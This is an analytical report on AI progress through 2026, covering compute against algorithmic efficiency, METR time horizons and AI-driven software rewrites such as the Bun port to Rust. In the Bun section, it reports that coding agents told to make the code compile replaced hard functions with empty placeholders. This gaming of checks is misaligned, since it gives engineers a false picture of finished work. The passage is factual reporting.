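The other way is to hold compute fixed and see how much capability rises. Meta released LLaMA-65B and Llama 3-8B fourteen months apart and trained them with about 5.5 × 10²³ and 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The later model scores 7.6 points higher. Converting that lead into an efficiency gain requires an estimate of how many points extra compute adds. GPT-4.5 used about 15 times as much compute as GPT-4 and scores 11 points more, or about 10 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, matching the later Llama model's lead through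 compute alone would take almost six times as much compute. Its slightly larger training run accounts for a factor of 1.3, and methods and data account for the remaining factor of 4.4. The true gain from methods and data may be larger, because OpenAI's methods also improved between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, so a tenfold increase in compute alone probably adds less than 10 points.

Single pairs like these prove little, because the uncertainty on each older score spans 20 points or more. Ho and colleagues used many models, and their estimates of efficiency growth were somewhat higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. Epoch AI published the best-known earlier estimate in 2024. It estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain per year, with a plausible range from 1.8-fold to more than fivefold.

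Both comparisons can mistake other things for better methods. Phi-2 was trained partly on text written by OpenAI's models, but its compute total doesn't include the compute used to train those models. Developers also differ in skill. The LessWrong comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* gives an example in which the older model needed less compute. Gopher matched two families of open models from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with roughly a tenth of their compute. DeepMind's description of Gopher doesn't clearly explain the difference. Better training text is a likely cause, but an outsider would have trouble seeing it.

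A single capability score also hides differences between kinds of work. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on the software tasks in SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a test of identifying where photographs were taken. Efficiency may therefore have grown faster for software engineering than the general index shows.

### Data and model design in small experiments

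Patel and Han ran experiments to separate the causes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The text ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to Ultra-FineWeb, a far larger collection filtered by software that predicts which pages will help a model. Patel and Han then trained models using old recipes with new text and new recipes with old text.

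The study compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice, rather than by pretraining loss, because a model has an advantage on text that resembles its own training data. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient over the six years, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

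Halving every eight months would have produced a gain of about 500-fold over the same six years. One reason for the gap may be that 10¹⁹ FLOP is very little training compute. A single H100 chip could do that much in about seven hours, while Grok 4's training took 50 million times as many operations. Patel and Han suggest that the main value of newer designs was to make large runs possible. As runs grow, training can become unstable, and chips can run out of memory or spend too long moving data. An improvement that prevents these problems makes almost no difference in a run too small to have them.

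The result for data could be misleading in the opposite direction if poor text harms large models less, as Patel and Han expect. Small experiments can still show that a change has an effect and rule out rival causes, which comparisons of finished models cannot do. But efficiency figures from small experiments don't carry over to frontier models unless researchers find the same gain at several sizes. Patel and Han also studied only pretraining, so the 44-fold figure leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning since 2024.

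### Improvements that pay off only at scale

Gundlach and colleagues looked for this kind of change with size in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from an estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and found that these innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations in the literature added less than another factor of ten, which left more than 99% of the estimated gain unexplained.

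Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gain to the switch from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to transformers, which current language models use. Transformers have a modest advantage in small runs, but their loss falls faster as compute grows. When the researchers included this growing advantage, they could explain a 6,930-fold gain.

For example, suppose reducible loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.05) with an old design and C^(−0.06) with a new one, where C is compute. To match the new design at compute C, the old one needs compute proportional to C^1.2, so the new design's compute advantage grows as C^0.2. Each hundredfold increase in compute therefore makes the advantage 2.5 times as large, without any further invention.

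Freezing methods would therefore reduce future gains by less than the simple split between compute and methods implies. Part of the gain that researchers credited to algorithms came from using the transformer in larger runs, and companies would still get that part from a hundredfold increase in compute. However, if compute grows more slowly, which is possible under the forecast, the measured gains from methods will slow too.

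Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that this distorts estimates less when companies measure progress over short periods. In Davidson's example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in one year and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the next. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the second model, so the new methods seem 3.3 times as efficient. But with only the first year's compute, the new methods would match the old ones at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which makes them 2.5 times as efficient. The difference is small over one year, but over seven years the higher rate compounds to about 4,600-fold and the lower one to about 610-fold. The right figure for the forecast would lie between them, because compute would still be growing, but more slowly than in Davidson's example.

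### Do efficiency gains compound?

These multiplications assume that each year's improvement keeps its full effect when combined with all the earlier ones. Nesov has argued that many efficiency gains do not compound this way. Some improvements help only once. After DeepMind worked out how to divide compute between model size and the amount of training text, nobody could get the same gain by dividing it well again. Other improvements overlap, so two filters that remove the same bad web pages help hardly more than one.

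Overlap could greatly change a long forecast. If it halves the yearly gain from better methods on a logarithmic scale, those methods would make training 56 times as efficient over seven years, instead of about 3,000 times. With a hundredfold increase in compute, total progress over those seven years would equal about three and a half years at the past rate, instead of five.

One reply is that the long-run rate already allows for improvements that overlapped or stopped helping. Epoch AI's halving time is based on comparisons of whole models, so it counts only the combined effect of the improvements. The rate can continue even if individual improvements stop helping, as long as new ones keep arriving. Patel and Han's experiments are also evidence against the idea that most gains cancel each other out, since better data helped old and new designs by similar amounts. Nesov thinks developers found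 new pretraining methods in 2026 that were worth about a threefold increase in compute. One such discovery a year would be enough to maintain the past rate. The reply is convincing for the past, but it doesn't guarantee seven more years of discoveries, especially if the easiest ones come first.

### Claude models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP

The most direct evidence about the frontier came in early December 2026 from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect. He wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including ones that had advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many used considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays his clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

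Nesov had estimated a typical big model of 2026 at about 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times McCandlish's limit. They can both be right, because "most" doesn't rule out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more, as Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN. McCandlish gave no figure for any particular model.

Nesov lowered an earlier estimate of the training compute for the smaller Opus models. The old estimate for Opus 4 and its successors assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens of text per active parameter, or about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The new one assumes 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per active parameter, or about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nesov also reduced the estimate for Anthropic's next large pretraining run from 6 × 10²⁷ eight-bit operations to about 1.5 × 10²⁷ sixteen-bit ones. Outsiders had apparently overestimated Anthropic's runs by a factor of about four.

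Anthropic has a political interest in this message. Laws in California and New York set the threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶ FLOP, and the company has campaigned since June for a threshold of 10²⁵. The figure also leaves out compute that helped a model indirectly. If a smaller Claude model learns from text that Mythos produced, its total doesn't include the compute used to train Mythos. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 benefited this way.

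Even so, more compute cannot explain why these models beat Grok 4. Grok 4 scores 147 on Epoch AI's index, and the best model at the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scores 154. A Claude model that advanced the overall frontier in 2026 must have scored above 154, using less than a fifth of Grok 4's compute. Some of that difference may be due to xAI's inefficiency rather than a year of general progress.

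Kaplan's article on pacing, as 机器之心 reported it, also attributes most of the growth in capability to algorithmic progress. He wrote that a company might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one training run. He still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A hundredfold increase in a company's chips could therefore speed up progress even if its training runs stayed the same size.

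If Kaplan is right, automating engineering may take much less than a hundredfold increase in training compute, but it will depend on methods continuing to improve. The forecast would then overstate both how much compute is needed and how much of the progress comes from compute.

McCandlish's statement also affects how much progress a hundredfold increase in compute would bring. If Anthropic's runs had hardly grown and its methods had become ten times more efficient every two years, the increase would be worth four years of the company's recent progress, and Anthropic would have barely begun to use it. If its methods had improved tenfold every year, a rate that Davidson mentions as a rumour, the increase would be worth only two years. A hundredfold increase also requires less compute for a company that starts with smaller runs. Starting from 10²⁶ FLOP, it would reach 10²⁸, a fifth of the strict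 target based on Grok 4.

### The changes of pace in 2024 and 2025

If compute had driven most of the progress, the capability index should have risen faster when training compute grew faster. Neither of its two clear changes of pace, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, fits this pattern well. Epoch AI noted that the first coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. When nostalgebraist broke the index down by company, Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024.

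METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying the later acceleration. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute and staffing. They took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results. Scores on Anthropic's version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

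Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. In nostalgebraist's breakdown, OpenAI had already sped up before or early in METR's baseline period, which would also explain why the industry as a whole showed less acceleration.

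METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration, so something else must account for most of the extra speed. Compute may still have contributed to the underlying pace of progress, since training runs could have kept growing at their usual rate.

### Explanations for Anthropic's acceleration

One possible explanation is nostalgebraist's proposal that reinforcement learning gave a delayed boost. The main argument for it is that each company sped up only once. If reasoning models had doubled the pace in 2024 and AI assistance had doubled it again in 2025, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, and it isn't. The proposal fits the timing well, but it doesn't by itself explain Anthropic's delay, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already a reasoning model in February 2025. Anthropic may have increased its reinforcement learning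 only gradually after that.

Larger models could explain a sudden jump in scores. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Claude Mythos Preview, which belonged to a new and larger family of models. With that jump included, the scores fitted well if progress afterwards was only about 1.6 times as fast as before. This is compatible with METR's finding about compute if Mythos Preview followed the usual growth in compute and the Opus models released around the same time fell below that trend.

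Model size explains less of the progress in the months that followed. Between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the score on Anthropic's index rose by 4.7 points while pretraining loss fell by only 0.002. With Fable 5.2, the score rose by another 4.8 points, but loss fell by more, 0.011. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.2 is the same pretrained model as Fable 5 with further training. If so, Anthropic gained almost ten points in about three months without a larger model, first mainly through post-training and then with help from more or better pretraining.

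METR guessed that AI assistance with research was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. A METR staff member quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase described gains in compute efficiency as a very large component of the acceleration. AI could help produce such gains by running many small experiments, for example on which training text works best. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

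Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The unredacted parts give some support to other causes. As dprkay noted, two of the eleven researchers METR quoted named hiring as one of the biggest factors. Another favoured an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic removed the details.

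Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's assessment as evidence that Anthropic has crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. The threshold requires progress twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in this assessment or see the redacted evidence. METR's central estimate is close to the required factor of two, but its range is 1.1 to 2.9, so it is uncertain whether the threshold has been crossed. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the same acceleration may not apply to more complex engineering work.

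## How long a task can AI finish, and where does the trend lead?

The best models of late 2026 can finish about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person a working week, according to METR's tests. That task length has been doubling about every 3.6 months, and its length in 2032 depends on what drives the growth. If it keeps doubling at that rate, models will finish projects that would take one person thousands of years. If it grows in proportion to compute, the rest of a hundredfold increase would bring it to about six months of one person's work. Both projections are for well-defined tasks that a computer can grade, with the model failing half the time.

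### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring AI by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The version of the test METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with full instructions and a clear criterion for success.

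METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes three people one, two and four hours counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates. Each model attempts every task six times, with tools for writing and running code. Reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating.

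As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the last step is to fit a logistic curve that relates a model's success rate to the human time. With time on a logarithmic scale, the curve is:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR originally put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points imply that k is about 0.8. The curve then gives GPT-5 a 36% chance of completing a task twice as long as its 50% horizon.

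The horizon measures task length by how long people take, not how long an AI works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks rather than one long task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes another fault.

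### From minutes to a working week

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of older models with its enlarged set of tasks. The value for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The newest value comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays The Information's account of METR's November update.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
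|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about 40 hours | not reported |

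The doubling time has shortened, although its value depends on the period and the tasks. METR's January analysis gave 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. With the older, smaller set of tasks, the figures since 2023 and 2024 were 165 and 109 days. In August 2025, Greenblatt estimated in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that the doubling time was about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. At the latest figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, the horizon grows tenfold in a year.

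Several forecasters expected the fast pace to end soon. Greenblatt thought the data fitted a single jump when o3 appeared, followed by growth closer to the old rate. The post *METR Time Horizons* argued in early 2026 that growth of tenfold a year would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute spending. Reinforcement learning has since passed half of training compute, and the horizon was still growing tenfold a year in November. Cotra's median forecast in January was a horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. GPT-6 Astra has reached roughly 40 hours.

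Some of the earlier growth was easier to achieve than it looks on the graph. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed the 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that, for AI, tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises almost steadily. A model could therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 minutes with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

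This easy stretch helps explain the rapid growth between GPT-4 and the models of early 2025, but not the later growth, all of which came after the stretch. The length of task AI can finish rose from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra in at most 21 months. That is a little over five doublings, or about one every four months.

### Why long tasks are hard to measure

When a model passes nearly every task, the fitted curve reaches 50% success at a task length for which METR has few or no tasks. A few results can then move the estimate by many hours, which is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

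The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. To time three experts on a single one-month task, METR would need to pay for about 500 hours of skilled work, and some of the experts might not finish.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues extended METR's tests with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). There is now also a METR Capability Index (MCI). The longer tasks raise the limit of what the tests can measure, but METR estimated how long they would take people, so GPT-6 Astra's "working week" depends partly on those estimates.

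Such errors affect the level of the trend more than its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons rose by 28–47% when the analysis accounted for people who had tried a task and failed. A consistent error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

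At the current pace, AI progress covers a factor of 2.3 in only about four months. An error that grew with the length of the task would be a larger problem. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the recorded times would be too short for those tasks in particular, and the true doubling time would differ from the measured one. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more of METR's data.

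### Two ways to extrapolate to 2032

The simplest extrapolation is over calendar time. Kwa and colleagues started from o1's horizon of 39 minutes, assumed that horizons double every 218 days, and projected that AI would reach one-month tasks (about 167 working hours) in late 2029. They expected limits on compute to slow the trend somewhat, and more investment in algorithms to partly offset the slowdown.

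In 2025, Nesov gave dates for that slowdown. He expected the fastest growth in training compute to last until 2026, and the next size of data centre to arrive between 2029 and 2031 instead of in 2028. He treated the boost from reinforcement learning as a one-time gain of about a year. Under these assumptions, AI could complete one-month tasks with 50% success by 2030–2032, but not with 80% success.

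*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) turns the same idea into a model. The model assumes that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, and that efficiency improves through experiments, which also need compute. Between 2019 and 2025, both the horizon and compute grew at steady rates. In the model, this is possible only if the horizon is proportional to a fixed power of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon.

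One check of the model compared the larger and smaller members of two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers had trained each family with the same methods. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose almost in a straight line with compute, with a slope of about 0.45. With methods fixed, a hundredfold increase in training compute would therefore lengthen the horizon only about eightfold. That would extend GPT-5's horizon from 3.6 hours to about 29 hours, which GPT-6 Astra has already passed. Most of the gain in the historical trend depends on better methods, and in the model, progress on methods also slows when there is less new compute for experiments.

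Whitfill and colleagues then applied OpenAI's spending plans, in which growth slows from about 2028. This moved the forecast for one-month tasks at 50% success from 2029 to 2033, and at 80% success it put them seven years later than the simple trend did. There was also a hint in the data that returns to compute decline in larger runs. When the researchers included this, even one-week tasks were delayed by seven years, into the 2030s. GPT-6 Astra reached tasks of about a week in 2026, so that version of the forecast was far too pessimistic.

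The forecasts for one-month tasks also look late. A month of work is only two doublings from 40 hours, which would take about seven months at the current pace and 14 at the old one. But the disagreement about 2032 remains, because the two methods give different forecasts only when compute growth slows. If compute growth fell from fourfold to 1.4-fold a year and progress slowed in proportion, the doubling time would rise from 3.6 months to about 15.

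The next table starts from a task length of 40 hours in November 2026 and uses a working year of 2,000 hours. The rows that depend on compute include an assumed fourfold increase in compute since 2025, which leaves a further 25-fold increase to reach a hundredfold.

| Assumption | 50% horizon in late 2032 |
|---|---|
| Doubles every 3.6 months | 21,000 working years |
| Doubles every 7 months | 25 working years |
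| Grows tenfold for each fourfold increase in compute, as recently | 4 working years |
| Grows in proportion to compute, as at OpenAI from 2018 to 2025 | 6 months |
| Grows with training compute alone, with methods frozen in 2026 | 1 month |

The first row is hard to take literally, since nobody could time a person on such a task. Kwa and colleagues pointed out that an AI able to finish tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon without being infinitely capable. Someone who can manage a two-year project may need few new skills to manage a four-year one. If the same is true of AI, its horizon could at some point rise very steeply while its ability improves only steadily.

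The estimate of six months is probably too low if methods keep improving. It assumes that compute is what limits research, yet METR concluded that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration. When Whitfill and colleagues added the number of researchers to their model, halving the growth of compute slowed the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so hiring more people changes the result little. Their model leaves out AI that does research, which would change it much more. For a forecast that relies on compute and gradual refinement by people, a horizon between six months and a few working years is more reasonable than either end of the table.

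### How reliability shortens the horizon

A 50% success rate is useful when failures are obvious and cheap. An engineer who delegates a day's work and seldom checks it needs something closer to 99%. A simple way to estimate the difference is to assume that a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of a task. Its success rate then halves with each additional 50% horizon:

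P = 2^(−t/h)

The task length t is 0.32h for 80% success, about a third of the 50% horizon h, and only 0.0145h for 99% success. To complete an eight-hour task 99% of the time, a model would need a 50% horizon of about 550 hours, more than three months of work.

METR's data suggest assuming a constant failure rate is optimistic. GPT-5's 50% horizon is 137 minutes, so a constant failure rate implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR measured 25. For o3, it implies 30 minutes, and METR measured 20. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones would distort the result. GPT-5's curve can be extended to 99%, but that is well beyond the 80% point that determines its slope.

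| Success rate | Share of 50% horizon, constant failure rate | Share of 50% horizon, GPT-5's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32% | 18% |
| 90% | 15% | 7% |
| 99% | 1.4% | 0.4% |

On GPT-5's curve, 99% success on an eight-hour task would take a 50% horizon of about 2,250 hours, more than a working year.

The assumption fails mainly because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A constant failure rate would give mixed results on nearly all of them. The variation in difficulty also limits how much repeated attempts help. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results, it completes 50% of all the tasks at the first attempt, and would complete only 67% with unlimited attempts and a perfect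 grader.

METR found that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates and expects the same at higher success rates. If so, the 99% horizon stays six to eight doublings behind the 50% horizon, or about two years at the current pace. If slower compute growth stretched the doubling time to 15 months, the delay would be eight to ten years. This is also why Whitfill and colleagues found much longer delays for 80% success than for 50%.

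If the 50% horizon reaches six months in 2032, the 99% horizon would be between 4 and 15 hours. Engineers could hand over tasks that take half a day to two days and rarely need to check the work, but they would still have to review anything longer.

### What longer runs add

A model can also finish more by working for longer, and models differ in how much they gain from this. On 5 December, METR tentatively suggested this was why the capability indices had not followed the sharp fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss. According to Techkoll, METR's researchers noted that Epoch AI's index and the MCI both let models use output tokens flexibly, and that OpenAI's models have differed in how much of their performance came from a stronger base model and how much from better use of long output. If they are right, a lower pretraining loss does not by itself predict a longer horizon.

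Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, measured such differences directly. They analysed ten models on 71 research and engineering tasks from two benchmarks, AutoLab and EdgeBench, in which a model keeps improving a solution for up to 12 hours or until its budget runs out. At each checkpoint, the score is that of the best verified solution so far. They described its growth with this formula:

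q/(1 − q) = S × (τ/τ₀)^κ

Here q is the average score as a fraction of the maximum, τ is the computation used so far, τ₀ is the amount used by the first checkpoint, and S is the value of q/(1 − q) at that checkpoint. The exponent κ describes how much a model gains from continuing. If κ is 0.3, doubling the computation raises a score of 50% to 55%, and a hundredfold increase raises the same 50% to 80%.

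S and κ depend on different abilities, so models with similar early scores can finish with very different ones. In formal mathematics, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had similar early scores and then diverged. The researchers fitted the formula to the early part of the runs and predicted the later scores with a typical error of 2.3 points out of 100, compared with 3.1 points when they assumed no further progress.

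Average scores rose from 38 to 45 between the early and final checkpoints, but the share of models improving on a typical task fell from 83% in the first interval to 48% in the last. More running time therefore helps some runs a great deal and is wasted on many others. In a replay of the recorded runs, a rule that stopped unpromising ones saved about a third of the running time and lowered scores by only 2–3%.

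On systems and software engineering tasks, models that were better at working with code repositories tended to get higher final scores, while those better at scientific reasoning tended to keep improving late in the run. This might mean that practice on ordinary coding tasks gives a model a strong start without teaching it to keep finding better ideas, but five models are too few to establish that. The runs also lasted hours, so they don't show whether the same curves hold for work that lasts months.

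### Work that the tests leave out

People often cite METR's graph to argue that AI will soon replace many knowledge workers, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes. METR rejects the idea that an eight-hour horizon would let AI automate jobs made up of eight-hour days. One reason is that METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people who are new to it, like a freelancer or a recent hire. Someone who has maintained a large program for years might need one hour to fix a fault that takes a newcomer eight. A model that matches the newcomer would then replace only an hour of the maintainer's work.

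The tasks are also cleaner than most engineering. A model doesn't have to find out what a customer wants, persuade another team to change its software, or choose between conflicting requirements. METR's agents did worse on the messier tasks in its original set. They also did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Code can pass every test and still be too poorly organised to maintain.

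In its November update, METR tested some of this missing judgment. One task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation is closer to an engineer's job than scoring arguments is, because it involves deciding what is worth building. These are only two tasks, but the same models can complete a week's worth of well-specified programming about half the time.

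Data from inside AI companies also show shorter horizons on real work than on tests. OpenAI reported a 46% success rate for its agents on two-to-four-hour tasks in October, which implies a 50% horizon of about two and a half hours on the company's real work. That is about a sixteenth of GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon on METR's tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found an even larger gap at 80% success. The horizons he inferred from the same models' capability scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's.

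Naam's ratios may exaggerate the difference. They rely on converting an index into a time horizon, and some tasks that people give to agents may be impossible. If more than a fifth of those tasks were impossible, no model could reach 80% success at any task length.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, but this is harder to establish. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks had doubled since March. That implies the horizon doubles about every eight months assuming a constant failure rate, or every four months assuming GPT-5's curve, which is about as fast as on METR's tests.

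If the tasks AI can finish in real work stay 16 times shorter than those it can finish in tests, real work is four doublings behind. That would delay the forecast by a little over a year at the current pace, or by about five years if the doubling time rose to 15 months.

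## How much software engineering has AI taken over in practice?

AI writes most of the code at some software companies, but it has taken over a much smaller share of the engineering work. Field studies with data up to spring 2026 suggest that AI tools save roughly a quarter to a third of the hours needed for each finished change or release. People still decide what to build, check much of the code and release it to users. Agents have done far better on rewrites of existing programs, where one engineer can now supervise work that would have taken a team a year.

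### How engineers spend their hours

Software engineers decide with customers and managers what to build, design how the parts fit together, write the code and test it. They also review colleagues' changes, keep live systems running and coordinate with everyone else involved. Meyer and colleagues measured how long such activities take in *Today Was a Good Day* (2019), a survey with nearly 6,000 responses from developers at Microsoft. The average day lasted about nine hours. Without breaks, it divided up roughly like this:

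| Activity | Share of working time |
|---|---|
| Working on requirements | 4% |
| Writing code | 17% |
| Fixing bugs | 15% |
| Testing | 8% |
| Reviewing code | 5% |
| Documentation | 2% |
| Meetings, email, helping colleagues, interruptions | 40% |
| Learning, administration and other work | 10% |

In one survey of developers, writing code, fixing bugs and testing took about 40% of working time, as much as meetings, email and other contact with colleagues. The survey had no separate category for design or for running live systems. Developers probably did some of their design work in meetings and some while coding, and they probably recorded much of the time they spent on failures in live systems as bug fixing.

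These figures come from one company before AI coding tools existed, so they show how much coding there was to automate. The market research firm IDC put application development at only 16% of developers' time in 2024, but it counted work such as testing, security and deployment separately.

### The port of Bun

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in the programming language Zig and wanted to move it to Rust because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that made Bun crash. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner describes how Claude translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days in May.

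Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel to translate all 1,448. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation, two others reviewed it, and a fourth made the corrections. The translated program initially produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which the copies fixed in parallel before moving on to failing tests. Within two days of the first full test run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six platforms.

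The port would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed a year to do it by hand. That is about 750 working days combined, nearly 70 times as many as the port took.

Sumner had to watch the agents closely. Early on, they used version-control commands that disrupted each other's work. When he asked them to make the code compile, some replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders. He usually corrected the instructions and let the agents redo the work instead of repairing the code himself.

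The tests also missed some mistakes. The port is known to have broken 19 things that had worked before, and the team has since fixed all of them. In one case, the agents translated a check almost word for word, but Rust leaves that kind of check out of finished builds. The check included a step the program needed, so part of Bun's development server stopped working. But the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one.

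Anthropic bought Bun in 2025, so Sumner had an interest in the result. He also had unusually good access, since he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model. The Rust version does work in practice, though. Anthropic has used it in its coding tool, Claude Code, since June, and the programmer Willison (2026) found evidence of it in his own installation of Claude Code.

### GitHub's agent software

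GitHub took a more gradual approach with the software behind its Copilot coding agent. Over 14.5 weeks, agents moved it from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub, the engineer who led the project, describes it in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026). He estimated that before agents existed, the work would have taken a whole team a year or two (quoted in Downie, 2026, *Making the migration affordable*). *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that AI use cost about $120,000 and that Toub spent roughly three weeks of his own time.

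InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that GitHub's team replaced the runtime one component at a time through 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review, while still releasing new versions to users. In GitHub's benchmarks, the Rust version was three to six times as fast as the old one when run as a separate program, and up to 21 times as fast when run inside another program.

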